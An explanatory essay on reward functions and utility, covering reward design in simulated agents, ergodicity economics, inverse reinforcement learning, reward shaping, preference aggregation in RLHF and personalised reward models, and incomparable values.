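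Booth, Knox and colleagues found the same dependence in a 200-step version of Hungry–Thirsty (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023). They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how long each kept the agent from being hungry, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. One function kept the agent fed about seven times as long at 0.8 as at 0.99. The learning algorithm mattered too. For two of the four algorithms they tested, the best of 107 functions gave a reward of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, the kind of function that had done so badly in the original simulation.

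They also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward function for this world. Sixteen submitted one that failed to express the task, because for at least some positions of the food and water, the behaviour that maximised it wasn't the behaviour that kept the agent fed. Twenty-two of the 30 had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of those 22 had discarded a function that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one standard algorithm.

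Most participants ranked the four states and gave each one a number. One participant thought being hungry and thirsty was worst, being neither was best, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The ranking is sensible for single moments, but an agent adds up its rewards, so with these numbers it does best by standing at the water forever. It gets 0.3 on most steps there, while walking to the food would risk many steps at −1.

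### What selection settles

Given a world, an agent and a fitness rule, some reward functions are better than others, and a computer can find the better ones. But which ones are better depends on the fitness rule, and the researchers chose that rule in these simulations. Nobody chose it in nature, where "fitness" only describes which creatures leave descendants. A creature that doesn't mind thirst will leave fewer descendants, but it hasn't overlooked a fact about what water is worth. If it doesn't want descendants, having fewer gives it no reason to start minding thirst.

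Natural selection doesn't lead to a single set of values either. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, trace an animal's rewards to the set points its body maintains, and those set points to evolution. They stress that evolution only requires organisms to be good enough to persist. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and no common scale makes one a better solution than the other. Evolution explains equally well why hay is worth a great deal to a horse and why it is worth nothing to a cat.

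### How wealth grows

The physicist Ole Peters has used a different argument to remove personal taste from utility. Bernoulli proposed his logarithm to describe how much people benefit from money, but Peters thinks it describes how wealth grows.

Suppose a coin toss adds 50 per cent to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40 per cent on tails. Someone who starts with 100 ducats has 150 or 60 after one toss. The average is 105, a growth factor of 1.05. After two tosses there are four equally likely results: 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are below 100. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical growth factor per toss is √0.9, or about 0.95.

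The gap widens as the game goes on. After 100 tosses, the average is about 13,150 ducats, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about half a ducat, and only 14 per cent of players have more than they started with. After 1,000 tosses, only about 1 player in 7,000 does, and a very few enormous fortunes account for nearly all of the average.

Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average across many possible cases equals its average over a long time in a single case. Changes in wealth aren't ergodic in this game, because no single player can expect to grow at the average rate. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, therefore propose judging a gamble by how fast it makes wealth grow over time. For a bet that multiplies wealth, this is the average change in the logarithm of wealth:

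(log 1.5 + log 0.6)/2 = (0.405 − 0.511)/2 = −0.053.

A player who wants the fastest growth will refuse this bet, just as a player with logarithmic utility would. Now suppose heads adds 50 ducats and tails removes 40, however much the player has. The gain is 5 ducats per toss both on average and over time, and after 100 tosses 86 per cent of players are ahead. The player who wants the fastest growth should accept this bet, as if each ducat had the same utility. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) extends this match between growth and utility to other ways wealth can change.

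The same player would also accept the multiplying bet if they could stake only part of their wealth. If they stake a quarter of it, heads multiplies their total wealth by 1.125 and tails multiplies it by 0.9. The typical growth factor is then √1.0125, or about 1.006, which is the highest they can get by staking any fraction of their wealth.

Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that we can evaluate a gamble using only a description of how wealth changes, without a utility function. This would make the evaluation much less subjective. Two people with the same wealth and the same bets should then make the same choices, and if one is more cautious than the other, at least one of them is wrong.

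Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied on behalf of economics in *Nature Physics*. According to the Tinbergen Institute's summary, *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020), they argue that Peters's work rests entirely on elementary errors. That is too harsh on the arithmetic, which is correct and useful. But expected utility theory can handle it by treating the 100 tosses as one lottery over final wealth. Someone whose utility is the number of ducats they end up with will play, since the expected 13,150 is more than 100. They know that they will probably lose nearly everything, and they think the small chance of a fortune is worth it. Few people would agree, but they haven't miscalculated.

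Calling this player irrational assumes that people ought to want the growth that a typical player gets. Sometimes that is bad advice. A person who has 100 ducats and needs 150 by tonight, like Bernoulli's prisoner who needed money to buy his freedom, should take the bet once, because it gives them an even chance of getting the money and refusing gives them none. People also spend their wealth and eventually die, so they have reason to care about more than growth in the very long run.

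### Bets in Copenhagen

People might maximise growth whether or not they ought to. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this with 18 people in Copenhagen over two separate days. Each day they started with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and learned how nine pictures changed their balance. On one day, each picture added or removed a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other, it multiplied the balance by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. Nobody told them that the days differed. They then made 312 choices a day between gambles, each a coin toss between two pictures.

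The researchers summarised caution with a number, η (eta). If η is 0, each extra krone adds the same utility, and if η is 1, utility is logarithmic. Peters's theory predicts 0 for bets for fixed sums and 1 for bets that multiply wealth. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, respectively.

That is impressively close, but the individual choices fit less well. Linear and logarithmic utility predicted different choices in 25 of the 312 cases. Participants took the logarithmic option 72 per cent of the time on the multiplying day, as predicted, but they also took it 49 per cent of the time on the other day, when the theory predicted they would mostly avoid it. The researchers also capped payouts at 2,000 kroner a day, which cut off the rare large wins that contribute heavily to a multiplying bet's average. Participants who suspected a cap therefore had a reason for caution unrelated to growth.

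*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) found that people were more cautious with multiplying bets only when they had to decide quickly. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger replication, with Peters among the researchers. They registered their analysis in advance and immediately showed participants how each choice affected their balance, whereas Meder and colleagues had hidden the results until the end of the day. All 58 participants were more cautious with multiplying bets. The statistical method pulled each person's estimate towards the group's, which makes the unanimity a little less striking, but the shift itself seems well established.

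Skjold and colleagues compared Peters's theory with a model in which each person applies one fixed utility function to every bet separately, and the evidence strongly favoured Peters's theory. They acknowledge that this model is only one interpretation of expected utility theory. A person with a fixed logarithmic utility who looks ahead to the end of the session could behave much as their participants did, taking more risk when bets add to or subtract from wealth than when they multiply it. To someone who has 1,000 and will stop after one bet, a toss for 400 more or 400 less is as bad as losing about 83. To someone who expects to finish with around 10,000, it is only as bad as losing about 8, so they can nearly ignore the risk. Looking ahead makes no such difference when bets multiply wealth, because the logarithms of the factors add up.

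Personal differences also remained. People who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. If everyone were simply maximising growth, the differences between them would be random error and shouldn't carry over. Skjold and colleagues also describe an earlier game in which players chose what share of their money to bet in each round. Players bet about 15 per cent on average, fairly close to the 20 per cent that would have made their money grow fastest, but individuals varied widely.

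### Shared tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes", 1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker made the bolder claim that tastes hardly change over time and hardly differ between people. When people behave differently, they argued, economists should look for differences in prices, incomes and experience. On their account, people want goods only as a means, and combine them with time and skill to produce the things they do want, such as the enjoyment of music. Listening to music makes people better at producing that enjoyment.

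Suppose Ida has listened to opera for years and gets 6 units of enjoyment from an hour of it. Tom is new to it and gets 2. Both get 4 units from an hour of football, and both want as much enjoyment as possible. Ida goes to the opera and Tom goes to the match, although their utility functions are identical. If someone took Tom to the opera every week, he might eventually choose it too, and Stigler and Becker would say that his taste hadn't changed.

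"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", by George Stigler and Gary Becker, proposes that tastes are stable over time and similar among people, a hypothesis that can't be proved directly. It is attractive because it discourages economists from lazily explaining behavior by a change in taste, which can account for anything. But they can still explain almost anything by appealing to experience that no one has observed.

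Even if they are right, an evening at the opera is still worth 6 an hour to Ida and only 2 to Tom. Ida and Tom share a utility function over enjoyment, but how much enjoyment an outcome produces depends on who receives it. This resembles putting an animal's needs into the state so that one reward function can serve every animal.

### Where new ends come from

Stigler and Becker assume that experience changes how well people can get what they have always wanted. Experience may also give people new things to want. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, asks how people acquire ends, the things they value for their own sake. Evolution supplies some, such as food and the avoidance of pain, and probably also company and novelty, which very young children seek even when they gain nothing else from them.

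Other ends come from conditioning. If a light regularly comes on just before a rat gets sugar water, the rat will later press a lever that only turns on the light. An experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, which Rigoli describes, is evidence that the rat isn't pressing the lever because it still expects sugar. After the rats had learned about the light, the researchers gave them the sugar together with a drug that made them ill, which normally puts rats off a food. The rats still pressed the lever for the light.

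A standard learning rule makes this less mysterious. Each time the light appears, its value V changes to

V + α(R − V),

where R is the value of what follows and α is the learning rate. If the sugar is worth 10 and α is 0.2, the light's value rises from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and so on towards 10. If the sugar later loses its appeal while the light is off, the rule leaves the light's value where it was. Only seeing the light without anything good after it will bring the value down. This can't be the whole story, because in other experiments animals did stop responding to a signal for food once the food had lost its value. Rigoli concludes that a signal can be valuable both for itself and for what it predicts.

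Rigoli suggests that wanting things for their own sake saves a great deal of thought, although it seems wasteful to want a light that no longer leads to anything. A person who simply wants money doesn't have to work out what it will buy each time, much as a chess player can aim to win a rook without foreseeing the checkmate.

People also adopt ends from one another. Parents may condition a child to value passing exams for its own sake by rewarding passes with cake. A person can also take up an end just because someone else pursues it, which Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning. This may have evolved because it helps people learn from others and cooperate. It is less clear how people come to value something as abstract as tradition. Rigoli speculates that someone who has won approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might infer a general value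 that covers all three, but nobody has tested this.

If ends arise this way, two children born with the same wants can grow up to want different things. Stigler and Becker could reply that the rat has always wanted some inner state that the light now produces, and that would be hard to disprove.

Their argument would make worth less personal only if people share one set of basic tastes, and Peters's would do so only if they all want their money to grow as fast as possible. Selection and conditioning explain how an agent got its values, but those values are still its own. If Anna loves concerts because her mother took her to one every month, the ticket is still worth more to her than to a neighbour who grew up without music, and neither has made a mistake.

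## Can we tell what a reward is worth to someone else?

A concert ticket seems to be worth more to Anna than to a neighbour who grew up without music. To check this, we would have to work out what each of them wants, usually from what they do, and then compare the two on one scale. Working out what someone wants is hard, and it isn't clear that any amount of watching people choose would be enough to make the comparison.

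### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem by inferring the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines reward functions that would make them perform well. A reward function is often much shorter than a description of the behaviour. "Deliver parcels quickly" is shorter than a list of what to do at every corner of a building, and it still applies in the next building.

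The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy, is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest gives a reward of 0 for everything. Every policy then has a return of 0, so whatever we saw the agent do was optimal.

Suppose we watch the delivery robot, which has a discount factor of 0.9 and a customer who is home six times in ten. It always takes the ramp and never uses the locker. If c, l, d and k are its rewards for climbing, crossing the landing, delivering and using the locker, all we learn is that

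c + 0.9l + 0.486d ≥ k.

The robot's actual rewards of −1, 0, 10 and 2 satisfy this, since 3.86 is more than 2. But four zeros also satisfy it, as does a reward of 1,000 for delivering.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This rules out the zeros, but alone it can give strange answers. If rewards have to lie between −10 and 10, the widest margin comes from giving 10 each for climbing, crossing and delivering and −10 for the locker, so we would conclude that climbing a ramp is worth as much to the robot as making a delivery, and that the locker has the lowest possible worth.

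Many later methods assume that people choose noisily, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(value). If every reward were 0, a robot choosing this way would use the ramp and the locker equally often, so taking the ramp 87 per cent of the time is evidence that the rewards are not all 0. Under this assumption, the ramp must be worth log(0.87/0.13), or about 1.9, more than the locker, which is correct.

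### A bicycle on four squares

Knowing how much better one option is than another still doesn't determine the rewards. The reason comes from work on reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to help an agent learn. They need to know that these additions won't change what the agent should do. In a well-known failure quoted in a lecture by Klassen (2016), two researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

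Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to do it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Over n moves from a starting state s₀, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in between all cancel. If the ride ends at a goal with a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on its route. Every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

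We can see this in a simplified version of Klassen's bicycle example. Four squares lie in a row, with the goal just past the fourth. Each move gives a reward of -1, except the move to the goal, which gives 100. Rewards are not discounted. The last two columns use potentials for squares 1 to 4, and the goal's potential is 0.

| Ride | Original reward | Extra 3 for each move forward between squares | Potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 | Potentials 0, 50, −20, 10 |
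| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 49 |
| 2 to 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −71 |
| 3 to 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 29 |
| 4 to goal | 100 | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Straight from 1 to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 | 97 |
| 1 to 2 and back to 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it can earn unlimited reward without reaching the goal. Going forward and back under either set of potentials gives a total reward of −2, as it did originally, and the best policy is to ride straight to the goal. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of addition can make the agent choose badly unless we know more about its environment.

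This is useful to a designer, but it makes rewards harder for an observer to infer from behavior. The last column looks like the rewards of someone who loves square 2 and dreads square 3, yet this rider behaves exactly like one who only wants to arrive. Observing noisy choices doesn't help either, because shaping lowers the value of every option in a state by the same Φ(s), so the odds between them don't change.

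Watching the rider under different conditions can help us tell which rewards the rider has. Suppose we close the road to the goal and let the rider get off at any square, with no reward for getting off. A rider with the original rewards gets off immediately, while one with the rewards in the last column first rides to square 2 and collects 49. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies every change to a reward function that leaves the best policies unchanged, and explains in general why combining several sources of data leaves less doubt about the rewards.

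### The student who missed the deadline

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and submits it late. Most of us would explain this by saying that the student wanted to be on time and underestimated the work. The behaviour also fits a student who wanted to be late and planned it perfectly, or one who had no aim and would have done the same whatever was at stake.

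Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of an explanation of any policy, because p can ignore R and always produce π. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that we know the policy perfectly.

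The usual response would be to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation makes things worse. A sensible explanation has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A silly explanation needs only a description of the behaviour and a rule that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

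We can also reverse both halves of the sensible explanation, so that the student wants to miss deadlines but plans so badly that they usually meet or nearly meet them. This version predicts the same actions and takes only a few more characters of code. An assistant that believed this version would try to help the student by making every paper late.

The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than silly ones is a conjecture, and the argument for it depends on which programming languages count as reasonable. But the reversed explanation is a problem even if that claim is false. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply them. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. We made one when we measured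 Anna's utility for a book, since we assumed that she didn't misjudge the gambles.

### Learning how people go wrong

Shah and colleagues tried to find out how little we need to assume. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the person does reasonably well or that we know what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, a neural network learns how the person plans, including their mistakes, from the tasks with known rewards, and then infers the rewards in the others.

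They tested this on simulated agents that moved around a grid and were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. Learning an agent's bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned imprecisely, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Exact planning with a slightly wrong model of the agent gave better results.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, again using examples where the rewards are known. The network did almost as well as possible on Shah and colleagues' problem. In simulated robotics tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

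Both replies accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and get around it by starting with some known rewards. That works well for a robot. If we ask a volunteer to put the red block in the box, we know what they are trying to do and can see how they typically go about it. It's much harder with careers or friendships, since nobody has a collection of people's true aims to train on. The method also requires people to behave the same way when we use it as they did in the training examples.

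Most people would accept that students generally try to meet deadlines, and this assumption is enough to reject the reversed explanation. It is harder to choose between similar explanations, such as whether a person is impatient or has misjudged the time. Shah and colleagues point out that if we mistook the student's poor estimate for a love of immediate rewards, we might conclude that the student enjoyed writing late at night. An AI trying to help might then delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

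People's behaviour also changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumes they follow a fixed policy. Someone who always orders soup may like it best, or may not yet have tried a dish they would like more.

### Sixty people and forty

Suppose we know everyone's preferences and have to choose between two options for a group of 100 people. Sixty people gain 1 unit of utility from option A and nothing from option B. The other 40 gain 3 from B and nothing from A. B has the higher total, 120 to 60. But the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so we can triple the numbers for the 60 without changing any of their preferences. A then has the higher total, 180 to 120.

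| | Total for A | Total for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 3 = 120 |
| Utilities of the 60 tripled | 60 × 3 = 180 | 40 × 3 = 120 |

Everyone makes the same choices in both rows, including choices between gambles, so we can't use those choices to work out which row is right. In the 1930s, the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle the question, because nobody can look into another person's mind and compare that person's satisfaction with their own. He recalled a story about a Brahmin who told a British official that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim, but he thought the disagreement was about values and couldn't be settled scientifically.

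The economist John Harsanyi defended comparisons of utility between people in 1955. He said we make them all the time, by imagining ourselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. If two people are alike in every way we can observe, it would be arbitrary to suppose that one of them feels ten times as much as the other. Where they differ, we can use what we know about how upbringing and temperament affect people. Harsanyi thought these comparisons were judgements of fact, though they may be mistaken.

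He also proved a theorem about how to combine utilities, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses to justify adding them up when training AI systems. Suppose everyone's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose also that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. Then society must rank prospects by the sum of people's utilities. Even with this result, we still need comparable units, because both rows of the table are sums.

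Harsanyi seems right about large differences. A broken leg is clearly worse for one person than a missed dessert is for another. His method helps much less in deciding whether someone's gain is 1 or 3, and the result in our example depends on which it is.

Another approach is to set everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1. With two options, this amounts to a majority vote, which A wins by 60 to 40. This method gives someone who slightly prefers mushrooms to olives as much say as someone who is allergic to olives. Asking what people would pay gives richer people more weight, because by Bernoulli's rule someone who owns 10,000 ducats would pay about a hundred times as much for the same small gain in utility as someone who owns 100.

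### What a pooled reward model learns

Companies that train chatbots have to combine many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, treats all the raters as if they were one person with noisy judgement:

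P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If 60 raters choose A and 40 choose B, the formula fits best when r(A) is higher than r(B) by log(60/40), or about 0.41. If each rater always picks the response they prefer, we get the same 0.41 from both rows of the table.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users have well-off families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for students on low incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80 in 100 students prefer answers that leave it out, the reward model scores those answers higher by log(80/20), or about 1.39.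 Suppose reading about the grant makes each of the 80 students worse off by 1 and each of the other 20 better off by 50. Mentioning it then has a net benefit of 920, and would still be right if these figures overstated the benefit relative to the harm by a factor of ten.

A pooled reward model doesn't always follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks responses by their Borda count. This is an old voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to the others. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to C and C to A:

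| Response | Wins against the other two | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B wins, although most raters think A is the best of the three. If we remove C, which every rater thinks is worse than B, A wins by 60 to 40. The response that the reward model scores highest therefore depends on which bad responses the developers included. The 60 raters who prefer A can also make it win by pretending to prefer C to B. B's average then falls to 40 per cent, C's rises to 50, and A wins with 60. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result from 2025, that RLHF does respect majorities if only one person rates each pair.

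Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a set of comparisons in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers to ordinary questions.

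They have the model predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range may mean that raters judged by different standards. When they ranked responses by the bottom of the range, one version of the model ranked the harmful answer higher only 13 per cent of the time, and it was almost as good as the ordinary pooled model at scoring helpfulness. Predicting a range reveals disagreement, but it doesn't recover the average utility. They prove that no method can always recover it from this kind of comparison, even with unlimited data.

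### Can inconsistency measure strength?

Raters' inconsistency might provide the missing information. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, while someone who strongly prefers A almost never will. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model raters in this way. Each has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))),

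where β measures how consistently people choose and is the same for everyone. On this scale, our 60 people gain 1/3 from A and the 40 gain 1 from B. If β is 3, each of the 60 chooses A 73 per cent of the time, and each of the 40 chooses B 95 per cent of the time. A gets only about 46 per cent of all the choices, so the pooled reward model favours B, as the totals did. If we triple the utilities of the 60, A gets 59 per cent and wins.

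Choices reveal how much each group cares here only because everyone has the same β. A person with weak preferences and steady judgement can choose each option just as often as someone with strong preferences and careless judgement. If the 60 were inconsistent because they were tired when they rated the responses, that wouldn't show that they cared less. As with the student's deadline, we have to assume something about people's mistakes before we can measure what they want.

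Even with this assumption, much of the possible benefit can be lost. Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the highest average utility that a system could have achieved, divided by the average it does achieve, in the worst case. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so with the least favourable set of users, even the best method achieves only about 40 per cent of the highest possible average. RLHF can do much worse: its training usually keeps the chatbot close to the original model, and under that constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in a vote, and it essentially matches the best possible guarantee.

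Haghtalab later returned to the question with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that people rated and the ones the original model tends to produce. If the two match, RLHF with a limit on its rewards comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee, so developers have a good reason to collect ratings of their own model's responses. Some loss is still unavoidable under any method, and a group can do badly even when the average is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether one system can offer the best guarantee to several overlapping groups at once.

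### A reward model for each person

We could avoid the trouble of adding people up by giving each person a separate reward model, as each of the three players of the video game had their own reward function. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models can judge what an individual wants. It used 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, but for meeting the user's personal criteria, the first kind averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. A reward model was right if it scored the first answer higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

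The most accurate model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. In this main test the models were given no information about the user, so they could succeed only when the user wanted what most people want or when the first answer was also better in general. The first answer was often at least slightly better. For questions about society and culture, its average mark for helpfulness was 4.97, compared with 4.30 for the other answer.

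Simply adding the user's earlier questions made the models less accurate. When another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy returned to its earlier level and often exceeded it. Four methods designed for personalised reward models, all using a small open model, were right between 49 and 68 per cent of the time. That comparison is a little unfair to them, because some expect several questions from each user and the test has only one.

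By contrast, a language model that could see each user's actual list agreed with the human annotators about which answer was better in 97.5 per cent of pairs. Current models can therefore apply a person's criteria very well when given them, and most of the errors come from guessing the criteria. Asking users for their criteria may be more effective than building a more sophisticated reward model.

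Personalised rewards avoid comparisons between people only if each person can have a different outcome. A chatbot that knows its users' incomes can tell one student about the Pell Grant and leave it out for another, and nobody has to weigh one student's benefit against the other's annoyance. A college with a fixed budget for financial aid can't avoid the comparison, because money it gives to one student isn't available to others. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a 2024 proposal to learn a reward for each group a system serves and then do as well as possible for the worst-off group. We would still have to compare the groups to know which one is worst off.

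## Can a single number hold what an agent values?

Even one person's wishes can conflict. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, preferences that break any of the four axioms have no utility function, so a reasonable aim that breaks one would show that a single number isn't always enough. Few people defend aims that break transitivity, but the other three axioms are easier to dispute.

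### Two careers

Completeness requires a person to rank any two options or find them equally good. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang for a possible exception, virtues such as justice and mercy. Chang makes a more careful claim in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Two things are incommensurable if no unit measures the value of both, and incomparable if no relation such as "better than" or "equally good" holds between them. Chang thinks justice and mercy are plausibly incommensurable but may still be comparable once we specify in what respect. For example, a policy of proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a parking ticket.

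Chang thinks incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory, which she takes to presuppose a common unit of value. She seems to be wrong about von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, which derives the unit from preferences. We found Anna's utility of 0.6 for the book by offering her gambles, without having to find anything that books and concerts both contain. A judge who consistently ranked every gamble over just and merciful sentences would also have a utility function.

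Options that a person can't rank are a more serious problem. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) asks how we should compare a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Suppose Nora has thought hard about both and finds neither better. If they were equally good, the same accounting job with an extra $500 a year would be better than skydiving. But Nora may still find neither better, in which case the two careers weren't equally good. No utility function can then describe her, because it would have to give both careers the same number, and any improvement to one would put it ahead.

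Chang concludes that the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Her other argument starts with a skydiving career that is clearly worse than accounting and improves it in tiny steps. If no tiny step can make comparable careers incomparable, then even the good skydiving career is comparable with accounting, although it is neither better nor worse, nor equally good. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this is probably a version of the puzzle about heaps, in which adding a single grain never turns a few grains of sand into a heap, but adding enough of them does. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, think hard comparisons are merely vague, like asking which of two balding men is balder.

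Whoever is right, a range of utility functions describes Nora better than any single one. Suppose accounting scores 8 for security and 2 for excitement, and skydiving scores 3 and 9. If security gets half the weight, accounting is worth 5 and skydiving 6. If security gets 70 per cent, accounting is worth 6.2 and skydiving 4.8. If Nora hasn't settled on a weight between these two, neither career is better overall. Raising accounting's security score to 8.1 doesn't change this, because with equal weights accounting is still worth only 5.05, less than skydiving's 6.

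Nora has to take one job, but her choice may reveal very little, because she might have taken the other just as readily. This weakens the argument that her choice will reveal a trade-off. A better argument for the single number is that unsettled values can lose her money. Nora might swap the better-paid accounting job for skydiving, and later swap skydiving for the ordinary accounting job. She has no objection to either swap, yet she ends up $500 a year worse off. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up, but for a machine that makes thousands of choices a day, a fixed trade-off may be much easier. That is a reason to give the machine a fixed trade-off, but it doesn't show that Nora already has one.

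### A limit on the average

In a constrained decision problem, an agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some limit. Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show that this can break independence. An agent makes two moves, each left (L) or right (R), and the four possible histories have these totals:

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
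| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent wants the highest expected main reward, provided that the expected second reward is at least 0. It prefers anything that meets this limit to anything that doesn't. Suppose it compares LL with a fair coin toss between RL and RR, and then compares them again after we mix each with an equal chance of RR:

| Option | Expected main reward | Expected second reward |
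| --- | --- | --- |
| LL for certain | 1 | −1 |
| Toss between RL and RR | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half LL, half RR | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half the toss, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 |

At first the agent prefers the toss, because LL breaks the limit. After the mixing, both options meet the limit, and the agent prefers the one containing LL. Independence rules out this reversal, because we mixed the same thing into both options.

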